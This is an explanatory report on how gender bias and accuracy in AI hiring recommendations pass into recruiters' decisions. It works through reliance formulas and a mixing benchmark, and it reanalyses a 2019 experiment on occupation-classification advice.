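# How bias in machine recommendations passes into human decisions, compared with accuracy

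## Accuracy, bias and advice from a model

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person sees a model's prediction or recommendation and then makes the final choice. A judge may see a risk score before ruling on bail, and a doctor may see a model's reading of a scan. Organisations usually leave the choice to a person because mistakes in such settings can do serious harm and someone has to answer for them. Much of what researchers know about the practice comes from experiments. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) found experiments on rearrest prediction, diagnosis, lending and admissions, as well as on lower-stakes tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews.

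Suppose a recruiter reads 200 applications for one kind of job, sees which applicants a model would interview, and then decides whom to interview. The model is right more often than the recruiter, but it overlooks qualified women more often than qualified men. Both its accuracy and its bias can affect the recruiter's decisions, though not necessarily in the same proportion. The recruiter may choose better people than before and also pass over more good women than before.

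### Measuring accuracy and gaps between groups

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants who are selected, the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants who are selected, and the selection rate is the share of all applicants who are selected. A group gap is the difference between two groups in one of these rates. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) subtract the men's true positive rate from the women's, so a negative gap favours men.

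Two models can be equally accurate but have very different gaps between groups. In the invented figures below, 100 women and 100 men apply, and half of each group is qualified.

| | Model A: women | Model A: men | Model B: women | Model B: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
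| Correct decisions | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 64% | 96% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 4% | 36% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 34% | 66% |

Both models select 100 people and get 160 of the 200 decisions right, and they are equally accurate within each sex. Yet Model A has no group gap, while Model B has a gap of −32 percentage points. Accuracy does not reflect this difference because Model B rejects qualified women and selects unqualified men, and accuracy counts both errors the same way.

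The measured gap also depends on which rate is compared. Suppose 60 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women were qualified, and a model used Model A's rates for everyone, selecting 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified. It would select 56 men and 44 women, so the gap in selection rate would be −12 points, while the gap in true positive rate would be zero. The zero gap will not reassure someone who thinks the difference in qualifications is itself an injustice, or an artefact of how the employer measures them.

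Peng and colleagues had a practical reason for preferring the true positive rate. Their participants had to pick exactly four people from a slate of eight, four of whom were qualified. Each time they left out a qualified person, they had to pick an unqualified one instead, so the true positive rate was equal to accuracy.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Most writers on fairness use "bias" to mean a group gap, as this report does unless otherwise stated. Statisticians more often mean a systematic error, one that recurs on a recognisable type of case. A model that underrates everyone with a career break makes a systematic error, unlike one that misreads applications at random. The systematic error produces a group gap if career breaks are more common among qualified women than among qualified men. If breaks are equally common in both groups, the error need not produce a gap, but it still harms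 people with breaks.

The remaining sense of bias comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe yes-or-no judgements. The theory separates how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say yes. Bias is a shift in the threshold for saying yes. By the theory's standard measure, Model B separates qualified from unqualified applicants equally well among women and among men, and its gap between the groups comes entirely from a stricter cut-off for women.

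Some researchers apply the same idea to the advice rather than to the applicants. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses "response bias" to mean a person's general readiness to accept a model's advice, whatever its quality. A recruiter could have a strong response bias of this kind and no group gap.

### Who decides, and how far they rely on the model

To see how a model's accuracy and bias affect human decisions, researchers compare three kinds of decision on the same cases. Model-only decisions are those the employer would make by interviewing exactly the people the model recommends. Human-only decisions come from people who see no advice, and hybrid decisions come from people who see the model's advice and then choose. Each kind has its own accuracy and gap between groups. The human-only results are needed because a gap in the hybrid decisions may have existed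 without the model.

Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured one or both, and finds that researchers measure them differently. Ten of the studies looked only at whether the final decision matched good or bad advice. This method counts a person as relying sensibly on the advice even if they would have made the same choice without it. Another ten recorded a first judgement before showing the advice, then counted how often people switched to agree with a correct model and how often they held out against a wrong one. This second method measures influence better, but it is slightly artificial because everyone has to commit to an answer first. Twenty of the 22 studies also used novices as participants, so there is less evidence about working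 professionals than the size of the literature suggests.

Neither term refers to groups, and a person who relies on a model's advice equally for each group can still produce unequal results. A recruiter who accepts half of Model B's mistaken picks, regardless of sex, lets through nine unqualified men and one unqualified woman.

### How much of a model's accuracy reaches the decision

Accuracy transfer is the change in hybrid accuracy that follows a change in the model's accuracy. It is the natural benchmark for bias transfer, which is the change in the hybrid group gap that follows a change in the model's group gap. There is much more evidence on accuracy than on bias, though less of it bears directly on transfer than one might expect.

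*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) is the broadest summary. This meta-analysis pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the person or the model working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In tasks where people chose among fixed options, as a recruiter does, the second difference was g = −0.27.

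The results depended on whether people or the model performed better alone. Where people did, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). Where the model did, the combination performed worse than the model alone (g = −0.54) but better than people alone (g = 0.74). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the advice. They cite an experiment in which the models for different tasks were all 73% accurate. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the model, which was still below the model's own score. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the model.

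In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) later had AI agents find, read and code the studies, this time only those that used generative AI. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. The results were close to the earlier ones, with g = 0.53 against people alone and −0.35 against the better of the person and the AI. The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Smaller studies also reported larger gains over people alone, so the 0.53 may be somewhat too high. Still, both sets of studies show the same pattern.

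These averages cannot give a rate of transfer because the experiments behind them differ in task, participants and model all at once. Measuring accuracy transfer requires changing only the model.

Berger and colleagues come closer to a mechanism. They reanalysed ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. The models were right 77% of the time. When a model contradicted a person's first judgement and was correct, people adopted its answer in only 34% of cases; when it contradicted them and was wrong, they held their ground in 80%. Under-reliance was thus the commoner failing, and people were not very good at telling the two situations apart. Berger and colleagues describe the outcome with a short formula. Write *h* for the person's accuracy alone, *m* for the model's, *r* for the rate at which people accept correct opposing advice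 and *f* for the rate at which they accept wrong opposing advice. Then

hybrid accuracy = *h* × *m* + *h* × (1 − *m*) × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *h*) × *m* × *r*

The terms cover the cases where the person and the model are both right, where the person rightly resists the model's advice, and where the person rightly accepts it. The formula assumes that people and models err independently and that nobody abandons an answer the model agrees with. For a person who is right 70% of the time, with *r* at 0.34 and *f* at 0.20, hybrid accuracy is about 75.4% with a model that is right 80% of the time and about 77.8% with one that is right 90% of the time. A ten-point improvement in the model's accuracy therefore improves the accuracy of the decision by less than two and a half points.

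That calculation holds people's habits fixed, but habits may change with the quality of the advice. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or a model that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and the recruiters knew which they had. In the theory behind the experiment, a recruiter can make the effort to judge an application correctly or simply follow the model, and the effort is worthwhile only when the model leaves enough doubt. A better model leaves doubt less often, so the recruiter checks fewer applications and doesn't catch the model's remaining mistakes. Over some range, a better model can therefore lead to worse decisions.

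Recruiters without AI were right 72.3% of the time. A model with 75% accuracy raised this by 3.1 percentage points, one with 85% accuracy by 2.1, and a perfect model by 12.5. Dell'Acqua reports that better AI made recruiters less accurate, but the difference between the two imperfect models on this yes-or-no measure is well within chance (p = 0.52). It approaches the usual standard of significance only on a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence (p between 0.05 and 0.06). Raising model accuracy from 75% to 85% therefore had no measurable benefit, while raising it further to 100% added about ten points. The evidence on effort is firmer. Recruiters with the weaker model spent about eleven seconds longer on each application, in a task where those without AI averaged twenty seconds.

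Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference between the two imperfect models would replicate. One model was described to recruiters as performing "very well" and the other as performing "well", so the wording may have caused the difference. Collins also notes that recruiters with the stronger model would have gained about ten points by following it every time. Both criticisms seem right, and the second fits the meta-analyses.

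The accuracy of a model's users also depends on how well the model's stated confidence tracks its correctness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which four groups received advice from models that differed in this respect but were all right 66% of the time. After advice, accuracy ranged from 67% in the group whose model gave the least informative confidence to 78% in the group whose model gave the most informative. A fifth group, whose model was right only 55% of the time, also reached 78%. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but an eleven-point range among equally accurate models is hard to dismiss.

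*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for such irregularity. In its model, the person and the AI each have pieces of evidence, some of which they may share. A person who correctly allowed for this overlap would never do worse than the better of the two sources. But a person who treats the advice as entirely new evidence counts the shared part twice, and a more capable AI can then make the pair less accurate.

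### Whether bias behaves like accuracy

In 2022 Peng and colleagues observed that researchers had studied how a model's accuracy affects hybrid decisions but had barely studied how its bias does. They wrote that it was unclear whether a more biased model would pass on its bias at a higher rate than a less biased one, as seemed to happen with accuracy. The comparison assumes a lot about accuracy, because although a model that outperforms people usually improves their decisions, much of its advantage is lost, and the amount lost varies with the task and the people.

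The question also has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is whether a model with a larger gap leads to a larger gap in hybrid decisions. Almost any steady habit of following advice would produce that result. The strong version is whether people take on a greater share of a model's gap when the gap is large, or a greater share of its gap than of its accuracy. Bias would be a special danger of advice only if the answer to the strong version were yes.

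A model's accuracy and its bias may affect human decisions differently. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats detecting inaccurate outputs and detecting unfair ones as signal detection problems. For a recruiter, unfairness seems harder to detect. A recruiter can spot a bad pick by reading the application, but a gap between groups appears only in a tally over many applicants, which a recruiter who considers them one at a time never sees. Recruiters also have biases of their own, which may reinforce or counteract the model's. In an experiment by Peng and colleagues, a more accurate model reliably made people more accurate, but the effect on the gap between groups depended on which model gave the advice.

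## How a gap in recommendations becomes a gap in decisions

Consider only the qualified women who apply to the recruiter. Let *m* be the model's true positive rate for them, the share it recommends. Let *a* be the chance that the recruiter selects a qualified woman whom the model recommends, and *b* the chance that the recruiter selects one whom it does not. Of every 100 qualified women, 100 × *m* have a recommendation and the recruiter selects a fraction *a* of them. The rest have none, and the recruiter selects a fraction *b* of those. If *h* now stands for the hybrid true positive rate (in the accuracy formula above it was the person's accuracy alone), then

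*h* = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b* = *b* + *m* × (*a* − *b*)

The difference *a* − *b* is the recruiter's responsiveness, or how much more likely the recruiter is to select a woman when the model recommends her. It is 0 for a recruiter who ignores the model and 1 for one who always follows it. The same formula holds for men, with their own *m*, *a* and *b*. The formula is true of any recruiter without further assumptions, but predicting how *h* would change if the model changed requires some.

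### When the recruiter responds alike to both groups

Suppose *a* and *b* are the same for women and men. Subtracting the men's formula from the women's removes the stand-alone *b*, and leaves

hybrid gap = (*a* − *b*) × model gap

Suppose the model recommends 70% of qualified women and 80% of qualified men, a gap of −10 points, and the recruiter has *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4. The recruiter then selects 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 75% of the qualified women and 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 80% of the qualified men. The gap halves to −5 points, which can happen without the recruiter noticing the gap.

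In the hiring task of Peng and colleagues, accuracy equals the true positive rate, so it passes to the recruiter at the same slope as the gap. If the model's true positive rate rises by ten points in both groups, the recruiter's rises by five. In most tasks, accuracy also depends on unqualified applicants, for whom the recruiter has a different *a* and *b*. Suppose half the applicants are unqualified, and responsiveness is 0.5 for the qualified but 0.3 for the unqualified. If the model improves by ten points on both kinds of applicant, the recruiter becomes only four points more accurate, while the gap in true positive rates still passes at 0.5. Bias would then seem to pass at a higher rate than accuracy, even though the recruiter treats men and women identically.

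Responsiveness differs from the conformity rate, which is the share of hybrid decisions that match the model. In the example, the recruiter agrees with the model on 81% of qualified women and 84% of qualified men, yet passes on only half of the model's gap. Some of that agreement would have occurred without the model's advice. Peng and colleagues found that people who had seen no advice matched the two trained models' choices 51% to 61% of the time, depending on the occupation.

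Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid the problem by defining reliance as the chance of following the model when it contradicts the person's own judgement. Their measure requires knowing that judgement, but it can be converted into responsiveness. Let *u* be the chance that the recruiter would select a given qualified applicant without advice, and let *r* and *f* again be the rates at which people accept correct and wrong opposing advice. A recommendation raises the chance of selection to *u* + (1 − *u*) × *r*, and the lack of one lowers it to *u* × (1 − *f*). The difference is

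responsiveness = (1 − *u*) × *r* + *u* × *f*

With *u* at 0.70 and the rates that Berger and colleagues found, 0.34 and 0.20, responsiveness is about 0.24. This is why a ten-point improvement in the model improved the user's decisions by less than two and a half points in the earlier calculation. Higher responsiveness is not necessarily better, because accepting more wrong advice also raises it.

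### When the response differs between groups

People may not respond alike to both groups. The hybrid gap then has three parts:

hybrid gap = (average responsiveness × model gap) + (average *m* × gap in *a*) + ((1 − average *m*) × gap in *b*)

Each average is the simple mean of the women's and men's values, and each gap is the women's value minus the men's. The identity is exact because the difference between two products, *xy* − *x*′*y*′, equals the average *x* times the difference in *y*, plus the average *y* times the difference in *x*. Applying this rule to *m* × *a* and to (1 − *m*) × *b*, then grouping the terms that contain the model's gap, gives the three parts.

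If the model and the treatment of men stay as before, but *a* falls to 0.85 and *b* to 0.3 for women, the recruiter selects 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 68.5% of qualified women, compared with 80% of qualified men.

| Part of the gap | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited from the model | 0.525 × −10 | −5.25 |
| Lower selection of recommended women | 0.75 × −5 | −3.75 |
| Lower selection of women without a recommendation | 0.25 × −10 | −2.50 |
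| Hybrid gap | | −11.50 |

The recruiter's gap is now larger than the model's, and less than half of it comes from the model. The recruiter responds more to recommendations for women than for men (0.55 against 0.50), even though women do worse than men whether or not they are recommended, so comparing responsiveness alone would miss the harm.

Switching to a model with no gap would not remove the other two parts. If the new model recommended 75% of the qualified people in each group, the recruiter's habits would still produce a gap of −6.25 points. If it recommended only 25%, the gap would be −8.75 points, because more women would then depend on how the recruiter judges people without a recommendation.

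*Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) considers the same problem from the designer's side, using a hypothetical judge who is more lenient towards women given the same recommendation. The algorithm must recommend 0.27 for a woman and 0.64 for a man for the judge's final decision to be 0.4 for both. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022), a survey of the field, notes that human discretion may also reduce a model's bias rather than add to it. Experiments are needed to show which happens in practice.

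### The mixing benchmark

To say that bias passes on unusually fast, one needs some idea of what would be usual. The mixing benchmark supplies it by imagining a very simple user, who copies the model on a fixed share *p* of cases, whatever the group, and otherwise decides as they would alone. If *u* now stands for the human-only true positive rate in a group, the hybrid rate there is *p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × *u*. Averages and differences preserve this form, so one share governs both outcomes:

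hybrid accuracy = *p* × model-only accuracy + (1 − *p*) × human-only accuracy

hybrid gap = *p* × model-only gap + (1 − *p*) × human-only gap

Either line can be solved for the copying share:

*p* = (hybrid − human-only) ÷ (model-only − human-only)

An experimenter can calculate *p* once from accuracy and once from the gap. If the two values agree, people take on the same share of a model's gap as of its accuracy. A clearly larger value from the gap would support the strong version of the claim about bias, that people take on a greater share of the gap. Peng and colleagues used a graphical version of this comparison, drawing straight lines between human-only and model-only results and looking for hybrid results that fell off the lines.

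The benchmark also prevents the recruiter's own gap from being attributed to the model. Suppose a recruiter working alone would select 60% of the qualified women and 70% of the qualified men, and copies the earlier model half the time. The hybrid rates are then 65% and 75%, a gap of −10 points, the same as the model's. Bias transfer is only one half, because the recruiter already had a gap of −10 points, and the hybrid gap would have been −5 points even with a model that had no gap.

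In this case *a* and *b* are each five points lower for women, although the recruiter copies the model equally often for both sexes. The part of the gap that doesn't come from the model may therefore reflect the recruiter's prior views of the applicants or uneven use of the advice. Telling these apart requires data on decisions made without the model's advice.

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) had people predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to use a constant weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, whether or not they knew something useful that the algorithm did not. This raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, people who could see which features the algorithm used departed from its predictions more selectively and had 25% less error.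 People do seem to mix the two predictions in this way, but a change of interface can weaken the tendency. The task also involved predicting numbers for products, which is quite different from making yes-or-no choices about people.

The closest published work to the benchmark is *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023). It models the final decision as the same mixture, and shows that the expected result is the same whether a person copies the model on some cases or averages with it on all of them. But it also lets the share of copying vary by kind of applicant and by group, and a model that treats the groups equally can then widen the gap between them. Suppose the recruiter who alone selects 60% of qualified women and 70% of qualified men is given a model that recommends 80% of each. Copying the model half the time for everyone narrows the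 gap from −10 points to −5, but always copying it for men and never for women widens the gap to −20.

Ge and colleagues prove the conditions under which no pattern of copying can widen the gap. For every type of applicant, the model must rate the group that people already disadvantage at least as favourably as people do, and must rate the other group no more favourably than they do. The model's gap must also be no larger than the gap in people's decisions. The model in the example fails because it rates men more favourably than the recruiter does. The conditions are strict, since where people's decisions have no gap, only a model that reproduces those decisions meets them. However, they guard against the worst pattern of copying, and actual patterns may be milder.

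Uniform copying is an easy benchmark to refute because a weighted average cannot lie outside the two values averaged. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) prove in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* that a person who gives the model the same weight in every case can never do better than both the model and the person alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations did outperform both, on average, in tasks where people were better than the model, so people in those tasks must have been choosing when to follow it. A gap in assisted decisions that is larger than both the human-only and the model-only gap would also rule out uniform copying.

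Selective copying can also improve accuracy while worsening inequality. Donahue and colleagues construct an example with three types of case in which the average error is 0.68 for the person, 0.44 for the algorithm and 0.40 for the two together. The difference in error between the best-served and worst-served types is 0.80 for the person, 0.83 for the algorithm and only slightly larger, about 0.84, for the two together.

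### Where the benchmark misleads

The copying share is a ratio, so it is unreliable when its denominator, the difference between the model's figure and the human-only figure, is small. People and models often differ widely in accuracy but by only a few points in their gaps. Suppose the human-only gap is −4 points and the model's is −6. A hybrid gap of −5 implies a copying share of 0.5, but −3 implies −0.5 and −7 implies 1.5. Sampling error alone could produce any of these. With 400 independent decisions about qualified women and 400 about qualified men, at selection rates near 70%, the standard error of the gap is about 3.2 points, twice that of the overall rate. In one of Peng and colleagues' tasks, identifying surgeons, the accuracy figures for one model imply a copying share of 0.25, but the gaps imply −3, which is impossible. It is safer to estimate the share from accuracy, use it to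 predict the hybrid gap, and report the difference between the observed and predicted gaps in percentage points.

A copying share measured with one model may not hold for another. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent longer on each application when the model was weaker, and Peng and colleagues' participants followed one of two similarly accurate models more than the other. The balance of a model's errors may also matter. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after seeing a model's advice. One model was trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. With the skewed model, people were worse at matching their reliance to the quality of the advice. The sample was small and made up of laypeople, but the result suggests that *a* and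 *b* may not stay fixed when a model's bias changes.

Even with constant human habits, *a* − *b* can exaggerate the influence of advice, because the cases a model gets right may also be easier for people. Berger and colleagues' figures suggest that they are. Across their datasets, the model was right in 77% of cases. People initially disagreed with it when it was right in 21% of all cases, and when it was wrong in another 13%. So people alone were right on about 73% of the cases the model got right, but only about 57% of those it got wrong. If these were the chances of selecting a qualified applicant with and without a recommendation, a recruiter who never looked at the advice would seem to have a responsiveness of 0.16. With the observed rates of accepting advice, *a* − *b* is about 0.37, although changing the recommendation on a typical case would change the decision only about 24% of the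 time. Assigning individual recommendations at random would remove the discrepancy.

The overall rate of agreement is an even poorer guide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. Their joint accuracy is 100% if the person overrules only the AI's mistakes, but 33.3% if the person overrules only its correct advice.

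The rate at which a recruiter agrees with a model doesn't determine the gap in decisions either. Suppose the model recommends 70 of 100 qualified women and 80 of 100 qualified men, and the recruiter departs from it on 20 of the 200 candidates. Each departure moves the gap by one point, so a recruiter who agrees with the model 90% of the time could end with a gap anywhere from 30 points against women to 10 points in their favor.

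### What would make bias pass faster or slower

Changing a model changes its recommendations in particular cases. How much its accuracy carries over into human decisions depends on how strongly people respond to its recommendations in the cases where it improves, while how much its bias carries over depends on how strongly they respond in the cases that create the gap in its recommendations. The two effects will differ if these are different kinds of cases.

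Bias and accuracy might pass into decisions at different rates partly because they can affect cases of different difficulty. From Berger and colleagues' rates, responsiveness is 0.20 (the rate of accepting wrong advice) on a case that people would certainly get right alone, and 0.34 on one they would certainly get wrong. A model that improves mainly on easy applications will therefore pass on little of its improvement, while a gap concentrated among hard applications will pass on more readily. Less of the bias would pass on if the model's mistakes about women were obvious from their applications.

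Overlap between what the person and the model know could have a similar effect. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) treat the benefit of advice as the value of what the AI adds to the person's own information, minus the loss from using the advice badly. A highly accurate model may add little if it draws on the same evidence as the recruiter. The paper is about the quality of decisions, not differences between groups, but the error it studies, counting shared evidence twice, could plausibly widen a gap between groups. If both the recruiter and the model mark applicants down for career breaks, a recruiter who treats the model's low rating as independent confirmation will penalise the break twice.

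A more accurate model may pass more of its bias into human decisions. Suppose the model improves from 70% and 80% to 80% and 90%, and the recruiter checks it less, so responsiveness rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If responsiveness is still the same for both sexes, the hybrid gap grows from −5 points to −7, even though the model's own gap is still −10. Selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits one's view of a group, would also add to the gap by making *a* and *b* differ between women and men.

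Deliberate correction would reduce the bias that passes into decisions, but it takes a sizeable effort. In the original example, a recruiter who knew that the model underrated women could close the gap by selecting 57% of the qualified women it did not recommend, up from 40%. The recruiter would also have to tell these women apart from the unqualified women the model was right to leave out.

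## The hiring experiment that measured both kinds of transfer

Peng and colleagues measured accuracy and group gaps on the same candidates for models alone, people alone and people with advice, so their results include every number needed for the mixing benchmark. They collected the data in August and September 2019, using models far simpler than today's. Participants saw only each model's recommendations, so the simplicity of the models matters less than it might seem.

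### Eight biographies, four places

The candidates were real people. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies that open with a sentence giving the person's name and job title, and trained models to guess the occupation from the rest of the text. Peng and colleagues rebuilt the collection, ending up with 397,907 biographies from 28 occupations. They hid the opening sentence from both the models and the participants because it gives the person's occupation.

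Models trained on such text tend to perform worse for whichever sex is rarer in an occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the share of women in an occupation and the gap in true positive rates of a model given first names and pronouns. Without those clues, the correlation was still 0.74. They also proved that such gaps compound an existing imbalance. Suppose women are 20% of surgeons, and a model recognises 60% of the women and 80% of the men. Out of every 100 surgeons, it recognises 12 women and 64 men, so women are less than 16% of those it recognises.

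Peng and colleagues picked three pairs of occupations that their models often confused, in ways that differed by gender: attorneys and paralegals, surgeons and physicians, and professors and teachers. Each pair gave two tasks, such as finding attorneys among paralegals and finding paralegals among attorneys. Each task had 200 slates of eight biographies, with two women and two men from each occupation. The balance matters because the mix of women and men on a slate might affect whom people choose, a possibility that several of the same researchers had examined in 2019.

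Three recommenders each marked four of the eight candidates. One chose at random. Another, a "bag-of-words" model, scored each biography for each occupation by adding up the weights of the words that appeared in it. The third was a small neural network, which can also respond to combinations of words. All three used the same interface, which showed either the occupation or "Not Selected" beside each biography, with no confidence score or explanation. Participants were told they could disregard the AI. They were American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and earned $15 an hour. Each could take part in only one arm of the experiment.

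With exactly four picks per slate, the true positive rate equals accuracy, and guessing scores 50% on average. The number of women chosen does not determine the group gap. A participant who picks one qualified woman, one unqualified woman and two qualified men has chosen two people of each sex, but has a gap of −50 points on that slate. The gap measures how much better people recognise the occupations of one sex than the other, which is narrower than favouritism.

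"Qualified" here also means only that the biography gives the right job title. A surgeon is a physician, and most professors teach, so picking a surgeon when looking for physicians is a mistake only by the dataset's standard. This may be why people without advice scored just 52% on physicians and 53% on teachers. The researchers tried to mask names but left in pronouns, so participants could usually tell a candidate's sex.

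### The better model helped people less

The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. The random recommender scored between 49% and 51% on every task.

| Task | People alone | Neural network alone | People with neural network | Bag-of-words alone | People with bag-of-words | People with random advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 60 | 79 | 66 | 78 | 70 | 57 |
| Paralegals | 60 | 87 | 68 | 78 | 70 | 56 |
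| Physicians | 52 | 85 | 61 | 85 | 66 | 52 |
| Surgeons | 61 | 89 | 68 | 82 | 74 | 61 |
| Professors | 59 | 85 | 70 | 87 | 75 | 59 |
| Teachers | 53 | 86 | 61 | 87 | 74 | 54 |
| Average | 57.5 | 85.2 | 65.7 | 82.8 | 71.5 | 56.5 |

Advice from either trained model made people more accurate on all six tasks (p < 0.01 for each), but on every task they would have been even more accurate if they had just copied the advice. This is also the usual pattern in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

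The neural network was more accurate than bag-of-words, or within two points of it, on every task. Yet people who used it did worse than those who used bag-of-words on every task, by 2 to 13 points. On surgeons, its users were six points less accurate even though the network itself was seven points more accurate. Peng and colleagues had supposed that better models pass on their accuracy at a higher rate, but in their data the network's rate was lower than that of bag-of-words.

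### What happened to the gaps

The next table gives the women's true positive rate minus the men's, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a gap that differed significantly from zero (p < 0.01).

| Task | People alone | Neural network alone | People with neural network | Bag-of-words alone | People with bag-of-words | Random alone | People with random advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | −2 | −4 | −3 | −6 | −3 | −4 | −2 |
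| Paralegals | 9* | 11* | 3 | 23* | 15* | 3 | 7 |
| Physicians | −2 | 9* | 0 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Surgeons | −6 | −7* | −3 | −16* | −16* | −4 | −13* |
| Professors | 2 | −4 | −3 | −6 | −3 | 4 | 0 |
| Teachers | 10* | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 | −3 | 3 |

Peng and colleagues concluded from these figures that the effect of advice on bias depends on the model. Without advice, people favoured women when looking for paralegals and teachers. With the neural network's advice, both gaps shrank and were no longer significant. With advice from bag-of-words, the paralegal gap grew from 9 points to 15, and a significant gap in favour of men appeared among surgeons, where people alone had shown none. The researchers wrote that the network had mitigated human bias, while bag-of-words seemed to have induced it. They also saw a trade-off, since the model that left people less biased also left them less accurate.

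The text describes the neural network as free of significant bias in every occupation and credits this "unbiased" model with correcting people's gaps, but the table marks three of the network's six gaps as significant. For paralegals, people's gap fell from 9 points to 3 after they took advice from the network, whose own gap was 11 points. The network's fairness cannot explain this drop, because its gap was slightly larger than theirs. Fairness could explain the result for teachers, where the network's gap was only 3 points, but random advice reduced the teacher gap almost as much, from 10 points to 3.

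Peng and colleagues noticed the resemblance between the network and the coin flips. They wondered whether advice that people find hard to understand makes them reflect more on their own choices, and suggested testing ways to require such reflection directly. The surgeon result counts against this idea, because the gap with random advice was −13 points, more than twice the gap for people alone.

### Why people followed bag-of-words

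To explain the difference between the models, Peng and colleagues calculated the percentage of each recommender's wrong decisions that people matched. An asterisk marks a figure significantly higher than the one for random advice.

| Task | Random | Neural network | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 62.2 | 66.3 | 74.4* |
| Paralegals | 62.9 | 63.4 | 71.6* |
| Physicians | 67.3 | 64.8 | 78.2* |
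| Surgeons | 56.1 | 64.5* | 80.9* |
| Professors | 60.5 | 50.4 | 70.4* |
| Teachers | 60.6 | 62.3 | 80.4* |

People accepted the mistakes of bag-of-words far more often than those of the neural network, which they accepted about as often as a coin's. On its own this could suggest that bag-of-words made people careless. Whether it did depends on what they did when the model was right, which can be worked out from the other tables:

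accuracy with advice = model accuracy × (match rate when the model is right) + (1 − model accuracy) × (1 − match rate when the model is wrong)

For surgeons, the bag-of-words model was right 82% of the time. People matched 74% of its decisions overall and 19.1% of its wrong ones, so they matched about 86% of its correct ones (0.74 ≈ 0.82 × 0.86 + 0.18 × 0.191). The same calculation works for people without advice, because Peng and colleagues also reported how often those people's choices happened to match each model's.

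On average across the six tasks, people without advice made the same choice as the bag-of-words model on about 46% of the biographies it got wrong and 58% of those it got right. With its advice, the figures were 76% and 81%. The advice therefore changed people's choices in (76 − 46) ÷ (100 − 46), or about 55%, of the cases where they would otherwise have avoided the model's mistake, and in (81 − 58) ÷ (100 − 58), also about 55%, of the cases where they would otherwise have missed its correct answer. For the neural network, both figures are about 30%. Participants seem to have copied each model at about the same rate whether it was right or wrong, and to have had almost no sense of when it was wrong. The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets were somewhat better at telling good advice from bad.

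Random advice persuaded people at a similar rate to the network's, about 33% of the time when it was wrong and nearly 40% when it was right. Perhaps the oddest result in the experiment is that people gave a model with 85% accuracy no more weight than random advice. They did not see through the random advice, even though Peng and colleagues report that it did not impede performance. People were right only 57.5% of the time without advice, so letting random advice decide a third of their answers should lower their accuracy by between two and three percentage points, too little to detect on any single task.

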